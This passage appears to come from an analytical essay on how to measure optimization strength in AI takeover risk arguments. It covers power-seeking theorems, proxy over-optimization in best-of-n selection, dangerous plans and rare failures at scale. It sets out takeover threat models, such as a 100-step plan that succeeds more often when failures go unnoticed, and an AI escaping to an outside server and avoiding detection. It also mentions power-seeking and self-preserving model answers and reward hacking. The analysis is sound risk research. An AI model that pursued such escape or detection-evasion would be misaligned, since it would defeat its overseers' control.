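3. Aligned agents, which behave as their designers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
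6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each claim a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument, then raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

An agent can seek power and fail, so strength of optimization matters most for the claim about full disempowerment. Suppose a takeover takes 100 steps, and people shut the agent down after any failure. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

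The agent does not need to be as reliable if nobody notices its failures. With 99% reliability per step, an agent that can start again unnoticed after each failure has a 90% chance of completing the plan within five attempts. An agent that repairs its own mistakes can also finish a long plan even if many steps go wrong. The argument therefore depends on how quickly people would notice a failed attempt, as well as on the agent's success rate.

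The outcome score doesn't measure how reliably an agent succeeds. A breakout from a secure network scores the same number of bits whether the agent would succeed in 99% of further attempts or in 1%.

An average success rate over random obstacles is more informative, but it can overstate the agent's strength, because people who want to stop it will look for the obstacles it can't overcome. An agent that can defeat 99% of possible countermeasures still fails if people find one of the others in time. The most relevant score is therefore the agent's lowest success rate against any countermeasure that people could realistically use.

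### Retargetability

The usual reason for expecting misaligned agents to seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is better in the other four.

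In 2021, Turner, Tadepalli and three colleagues published a theorem that applied this kind of counting to agents that always choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli later extended it to agents that don't. They look at how a decision procedure's choices depend on its settings, such as a utility function. A procedure is retargetable from death to survival if one fixed change, such as swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, turns every setting that favours death into one that favours survival. They prove that, for any such procedure, at least as many settings favour survival as favour death.

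This tendency holds across settings, not across repeated runs with the same setting. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also shows it, because it survives with probability 2/3 whatever its settings. If it faces the same choice ten times, it has only a 1.7% chance of surviving all ten. A utility maximizer also survives in two-thirds of the settings, but with any one of those settings it survives every time.

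The result therefore doesn't require any strength of optimization. The random procedure scores zero on Garrabrant's measure. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful, which is plausible because people want to direct the same system to many tasks. But an argument for takeover risk also needs evidence that the system reliably achieves whatever goal it ends up with.

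The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the share of settings that favour survival is not the probability that a trained agent has such a setting. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the two values would make robbery attractive, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements in which a crime has the highest value, without making a crime much more likely.

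Thorstad's "Dreamland" example reverses the conclusion of the counting argument by replacing an agent's shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, if Pac-Man had ten distinguishable ways to die, death would be the best outcome under 10 out of 12 rearrangements of the utilities. If agents behaved this way, designers could make them safe by adding harmless states. If agents treated all the harmless states as equivalent to being shut down, counting states wouldn't predict their behaviour. Padding the outcome space caused a similar problem for the outcome score.

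Thorstad (2024) also points out, in the earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that the 2021 theorem considers only policies that are uniquely best for some reward function, and assumes almost nothing about how designers choose that function. Turner and Tadepalli's extension removes the need for optimal policies, but it still counts settings without showing which ones training is likely to produce. These objections are convincing reasons not to use either theorem as a forecast. They don't show that trained agents would be safe, because training could still produce agents that seek power.

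Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful, pursuing it, and pursuing enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Even if agents did pursue that much power, proponents of the argument would still need to show that the agents could reliably obtain it.

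### Predicting where an intelligence will steer

Yudkowsky also argued in his 2008 writings on optimization that we can predict outcomes without knowing how a mind will bring them about. If we believe the mind is a powerful intelligence and know something about its preferences, we can predict that it will steer the world toward outcomes it ranks highly. For example, a spectator at a chess game between Kasparov and a much weaker player may be unable to predict Kasparov's moves, but can still assign a high probability to his winning because the spectator believes he is the better player.

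One argument about AI risk depends on the claim that powerful intelligences reliably get what they prefer. If that claim is true, and a future AI is a very powerful intelligence that prefers outcomes that are bad for people, the future will be bad for people.

The 2008 formula scores an outcome that has already happened, so it doesn't measure the reliability that this argument needs. Suppose an ordinary player in Kasparov's place would win half the time. A win then scores 1 bit, whether the winner would win 99% of further games or half. The win rate, or its gain in log odds over the baseline, does measure reliability. The gain is 6.6 bits for a player who wins 99% of games and zero for one who wins half.

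In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about a particular outcome through planning, design and avoiding obstacles. Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but good steerers can aim for completely different outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. More computing power and data may correct an AI's mistaken predictions, but they don't automatically make the AI steer toward what people want.

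Some risk arguments use the chess program Stockfish as an example of steering. Stockfish checkmates human opponents whatever moves they make. The corresponding measure of optimization strength is its lowest success rate across all the replies a human might choose, not the improbability of a single win.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention one exception, which is that the human can turn Stockfish off. Stockfish's basin of attraction covers what an opponent can do on the board but not what someone can do to the computer. The power-seeking argument depends on an AI that can reliably handle both. Unlike Stockfish, a general AI might understand its own off switch, but winning at chess, however often, isn't evidence that it would stop people from using the switch.

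Steering is also harder to score because agents can choose different destinations. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob loves it, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. An AI that keeps missing the target its designers chose may be bad at steering, or it may be steering somewhere else.

### A theorem about imperfect goals

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem that explicitly assumes a competent agent. In their model, a designer's preferences assign each outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent receives an imperfect proxy reward instead. The agent learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain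 for the agent to be safe.

Marklund and colleagues define safety using two benchmarks. The first is the best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve, meaning a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. The second is the average true reward when a capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to those preferences. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two.

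A humanoid robot illustrates the gap between the benchmarks. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world into something people would not recognize. In this argument, the danger comes from the robot's competence.

The best uninformed policy is safe by definition, because the threshold can't be higher than that policy's average reward. Other uninformed policies are also safe if they do equally well, which Marklund and colleagues expect in the settings they have in mind. The important assumption is that uninformed policies do much better than a capable agent with an arbitrary goal.

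The theorem also uses *attainability*, the highest probability with which any policy could achieve a given outcome in a particular environment. An outcome's expected attainability is its average attainability over the environments the agent might face. Attainability differs from a baseline probability because it describes what the best possible optimizer could do. For an agent that maintains a power grid's software, an outcome might include every future request and log entry. Any one such outcome has very low attainability because even a perfect agent can't control what all the customers do.

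If the agent's average true reward is at least as high as the safety threshold, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / sup p_att) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

- I(r\*; r̂) is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r\*.
- sup p_att is the highest expected attainability of any outcome.
- V† is the safety threshold.
- V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximizes the best unrelated reward function.
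- Bern(p) is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and KL is the divergence between two such coins in bits.

If the threshold is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome also has an expected attainability of one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) of information about the designer's preferences.

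Marklund and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as growing with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The other factor is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, because the agent needs alternatives if it can't reach the first few. For the power grid, they suggest the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each taking terabytes to describe. But identifying some safe outcome takes far less information than describing one completely, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

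The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single log entry. Real preferences aren't like that, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards across groups. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group rather than of a single outcome.

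They argue that grouping outcomes wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In their calculation, all outcomes in a group have the same attainability in any given environment. But a broad group, such as all futures in which the grid keeps running safely, could contain at least one attainable outcome in nearly every environment. The group's attainability would then be close to 1, and the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits. The second theorem would still be true, but it would no longer show that specifying a safe goal is difficult.

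The agent must choose a policy before it knows the outcome, which may still depend on chance, so Marklund and colleagues define the agent by its *expected* proxy reward. Defining it by an achieved outcome would include an untrained robot that happened to get a high proxy reward, even though uninformed policies are safe in this model. The argument needs an agent that finds the best policy, and so gets the highest possible policy score, in every environment it faces. The theorem gives no minimum for an agent that falls slightly short.

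The theorem's conclusion is also about an average. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an agent that gets a true reward of 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise is catastrophic in this sense, because its average is 0.45. The theorem doesn't imply disaster in every run.

Marklund and colleagues also consider agents weakened by a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies, measured by KL divergence. They prove that, however little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some penalty strength give better average results than any uninformed policy. The result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the actual environment. It shows that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but designers would still have to find them.

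In the model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce the risk by correcting the proxy as the agent acts. They leave open whether their results apply to AI systems that stop learning before people use them, since such systems may not be maximizing any reward.

### Evidence that models fail inconsistently

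If a model competently pursues the wrong goal, it should make similar mistakes every time it attempts the same task. If it has no stable goal, or can't pursue one reliably, its mistakes should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested which kind of mistake is more common by splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

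The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems that the models had to solve with tools, and questions about risky AI behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimizer step by step.

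In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions both take longer and produce more varied mistakes. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer runs had noticeably higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, though these results were very noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

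They also found that combining several answers to the same question reduces variance. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by about *E* without changing the bias. This is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo its actions and try again. Uncorrected random errors tend to accumulate over a long series of actions, which would make the 100-step takeover plan harder to complete.

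Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They still expect consistent failures when designers train a model on a badly chosen goal.

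However, error-incoherence describes what a model's errors are like, not how often they occur. For the software problems, the researchers scored a model's code on each test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a particular test with probability *p*, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is *p*. An agent that passes that test 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while a less reliable agent that passes it 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of only 0.10.

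This doesn't explain the main finding, since the questions with the longest reasoning had lower accuracy, but it does mean that a model can have a high value and still steer very reliably. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) makes the same point with an imaginary model that hardly ever goes wrong, even though nearly all of its error is variance. Its variance is 0.001 and its bias is one in a million.

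RobertM also objects that a model hiding its real goal could have little bias in tests and still be dangerous later. In the imitation task, small models had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing another goal, so the result may be weak evidence about misalignment. A commenter adds that the best strategy is sometimes random. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player moves unpredictably, and a measure based on variance could wrongly count this as incompetence.

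One commenter defends *The Hot Mess of AI*, arguing that an AI with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should fail in consistent ways, so inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence that a system isn't that kind of AI. One of the paper's authors agreed with critics that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and the blog post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

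*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A short chain of reasoning may justify only a few of the possible answers to a question, while a longer one could justify more. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, even if longer reasoning didn't make the models less reliable. Comparing longer and shorter runs doesn't rule this out, because the models determined how long each run lasted.

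The tests also required tasks with a clear correct answer, so they can't show whether a model has a hidden goal of its own. The researchers did the work in summer 2025 with the models available then. Time horizons have grown considerably since, so newer models succeed more often at long tasks, even if most of their remaining errors are inconsistent.

How long such errors will last depends partly on their cause. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of information it has already seen, fail to look for information it needs, or know the relevant facts and still choose badly. The post proposes a test in which researchers repeat the important information just before the agent decides. If this prevents most failures, better memory could make agents much more reliable without changing their goals. That would help people who use them for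 ordinary work, but would also make a misaligned agent more likely to complete a long plan.

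## Risk arguments that need only one extreme outcome

A takeover requires a long series of successes, but a system that fails at almost everything it tries can still be dangerous if one of its outputs is harmful enough.

### Selecting hard on an imperfect proxy

People who use best-of-n usually can't measure directly what they want from an answer, so they choose the winner by a proxy, such as a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The argument for danger assumes that the proxy overrates some outputs, that those outputs are too rare to show up in a few ordinary samples, and that hard selection picks them out because their proxy scores are so high. If using one such output would cause serious harm, the selector is dangerous even if it is bad at everything else.

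*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a "hack" that exploits a flaw in the proxy 2% of the time. The good answer has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, the mediocre one has 0.6 and 0.48, and the hack has 0.4 and 0.64. The proxy looks useful in ordinary samples because it ranks good answers above mediocre ones and hacks are rare.

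A single answer from this model has an average quality of 0.74. The best of four by proxy score averages 0.84, because the top-scoring answer is usually good. Selecting from 19 or more answers gives worse results than not selecting at all, and the best of 100 averages 0.47, because 87% of such batches contain a hack. The hack has an outcome score of 5.6 bits if outcomes are ranked by the proxy, and zero if they are ranked by true quality.

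Researchers call this effect over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the winners with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n it followed the formula

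gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the score began to fall.

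### What KL divergence leaves out

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by KL divergence in these experiments, but they warn against using it to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to get high rewards, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce similar changes in the gold score.

KL divergence can also understate risk, because it describes the whole policy, while the harm comes from the particular output that someone uses. Suppose a policy behaves like the baseline 99% of the time and otherwise produces an output that the baseline would give once in a billion tries. Its KL divergence from the baseline is only 0.22 bits, less than the 0.28 bits for best-of-2 sampling. If that output is catastrophic, the policy is ten million times as likely as the baseline to cause a catastrophe.

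Best-of-n can't do this, because it never makes any output more than *n* times as likely as before. Best-of-1,024 has a KL divergence of up to 8.56 bits, but it produces the one-in-a-billion output at most about once in a million tries. Someone who measured danger by KL divergence would therefore wrongly rank best-of-1,024 as the more dangerous of the two policies.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the baseline, yet are no better than the baseline by the true standard. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. These policies achieve their high proxy reward by making enormous errors slightly more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment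 under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this problem for a broad class of reward distributions.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Heavy tails also affect best-of-n once there are enough candidates. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error. The table shows the winner's average true quality for three kinds of error:

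- **Normal errors** have the same distribution as quality.
- **Rare fixed errors** add 10 points to one candidate in a thousand.
- **Rare heavy-tailed errors** are equally rare and add at least 10 points, with a probability of (10/s)² of adding more than *s*.

| Candidates | Normal errors | Rare fixed errors | Rare heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
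| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

With normal errors, half of the winner's proxy score is error, but its true quality keeps rising as batches grow. With rare fixed errors, the winner's quality falls once a batch is likely to contain an overrated candidate. It recovers when a batch contains many of them, because they all get the same 10 points, so the best of them wins. With heavy-tailed errors, quality does not recover, because the candidate with the largest error wins and is no better than average.

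The effect of selecting on a proxy depends on how heavy the tail of its errors is compared with the tail of true quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that if true quality has the heavier tail, selecting on the proxy stays useful no matter how strong the selection is.

A test with too few candidates can miss the downturn. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, *Whether or Where?* (2026) found steady gains with normal errors and a downturn with strongly heavy-tailed ones. It found no downturn with only slightly heavy-tailed errors, although the theory predicts one at some larger number of candidates.

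Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits and gain almost no reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed errors shouldn't cause a fall if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

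*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes one such dependence. Suppose that the proxy scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. Selection helps at first, then hurts as the highest-scoring wrong answers overtake the correct ones. The crossover comes at roughly

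n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1, this is about 260 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5.

### Limiting the pressure

The obvious reply to the proxy argument is to select less strongly, and recent work gives some guidance on how much selection is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further selection can't add much and may do damage. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

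Another option is to change how the selector treats high scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-*n* can get worse once *n* passes a threshold, and shows this happening on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper's alternative method limits how much a high proxy score can raise an answer's probability, and its accuracy doesn't fall as *n* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports steady improvement on the same problems with another cautious method. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-*n* that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one.

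These experiments measure a fall in average quality, such as more wrong answers in mathematics. They confirm that hard selection exploits a proxy's errors, but the risk argument also requires that some of the outputs the proxy overrates be extremely harmful. Whether any are depends on what the system is choosing, since a bad design for a virus or a power grid could do far more damage than a bad answer to a school problem.

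### Dangerous plans

Plans may be the most worrying thing to select by proxy. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested an AI that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky argued that the danger lies in a plan that a powerful search has found, whoever carries it out. If an AI designs molecular machines, he replied, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory directly or a person retypes them into an email.

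The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want to accomplish something so difficult that they can't find a workable plan themselves.
2. Only a powerful search through an enormous number of possible plans will find one.
3. The search ranks plans by a criterion that leaves out some of what people care about, and people don't understand the winning plan well enough to notice.
4. Someone carries it out.

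*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same point, arguing that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search and that it is a mistake to locate it in the AI that makes decisions. The matching score is Yudkowsky's measure applied to a single plan, which depends on how few possible plans are at least as good. The planner doesn't have to be reliable. The lucky selector, whose model of the world is right one time in ten, could find such a plan if people let it try often enough.

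Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a planner is lethal if it spends even 1% of its effort on how to kill its operators. Ngo also suggested limiting the AI to a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky objected that a description like "go save the world" is safe but useless, and that any outline useful enough to matter would have required the same dangerous search. This is a good answer to the idea that brevity alone makes a plan safe.

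However, a plan isn't dangerous just because it is hard to find. Chess programs find plans that no person could find, but they are harmless because the criterion is simple and the plans consist only of moves on the board. The argument applies only to tasks whose solutions involve the wider world, including people. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might design molecular machines without learning to reason about people, but he didn't expect the first such AI to work that way.

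### Does a working plan have to be robust?

Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips, so that they wouldn't picture a scheming mind. Such a machine could pick winning lottery tickets. Yudkowsky noted that a superintelligence can't do that without rigging the draw. It doesn't know how chance events will turn out, so it needs plans that work across most possible outcomes.

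Suppose a plan passes through 30 situations, and each has a 10% chance of differing from the forecast in a way that would ruin the plan. A fixed list of steps works about 4% of the time. If the plan also contains instructions that deal with nine out of ten of these surprises, it works about 74% of the time.

Nate Soares, who moderated the exchange, described Yudkowsky's view in similar terms. A plan that can hit a narrow target has to correct for obstacles along the way, including people's attempts to stop or redirect it. This argument requires the plan to be reliable, but a planner that usually fails could still produce one such plan.

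Some plans can cause harm without being robust. If the third step of a plan releases a toxin, people are harmed whether or not the remaining 27 steps work. Robustness matters much more when the harm comes from achieving the plan's final goal, especially if people will try to prevent it, than when the harm is an early side effect.

### Rare failures at scale

Even a system that nobody asks to search for anything can produce an extreme outcome if enough people use it. If each use independently has probability *p* of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in *m* uses is 1 − (1 − p)^m. This is the formula for pass@k, with a harmful output in place of a success. The table applies it to a system that produces a harmful output once in a million uses on average.

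| Uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The argument has only two other premises: developers will deploy such systems very widely, and a single failure can be disastrous. The relevant measure is therefore the failure rate relative to the number of uses. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent for one user but inadequate for a million uses if any failure would be catastrophic. Keeping the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 300 million runs without a failure.

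Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They propose a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test.

Their method relies on seemingly harmless queries still having a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They estimate this chance, the elicitation probability, for every query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. For the ten queries with the highest probabilities, they fit a line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. They extend the line to forecast risk for larger numbers of queries.

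For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has one in ten thousand. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or to two-thirds of what it was. If each further tenfold increase in queries also reduces it to two-thirds, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A thousand test queries could easily produce no harmful answers and still reveal this trend.

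Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

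They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a separate test, the method predicted fairly accurately how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

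A developer can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 20 as a warning that a problem is coming, but not to certify that a system is safe. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. People looking for weaknesses will change their queries when the first ones fail, which could make the risk much higher than forecast.

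### Harm from one event and harm that needs later success

The 63% figure is the chance of at least one failure, which equals the chance of disaster only if every failure is disastrous. If only one failure in a thousand leads to disaster, the chance of disaster over the same million uses is about 0.1%. The share of failures that lead to disaster depends mainly on what else has to happen after a failure to cause one.

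Some harm is complete, or continues by itself, after a single event. Nobody can take back a secret after it becomes public, and a released pathogen can spread without further help. For these cases, the right measure is the chance that the event happens at least once.

Other harm requires a long run of successes after the event. An AI that copies itself to an outside server still has to keep the server running, obtain money and avoid detection. Suppose one use in a million leads to such an escape, and a takeover then requires the earlier 100-step plan, where any failed step ends the attempt. Over a million uses, the chance of an escape is 63%, regardless of how reliably the AI completes the later steps. The chance of a takeover is about 0.6% if the AI completes each step 95% of the time, and about 60% if it completes each step 99.9% of the time.
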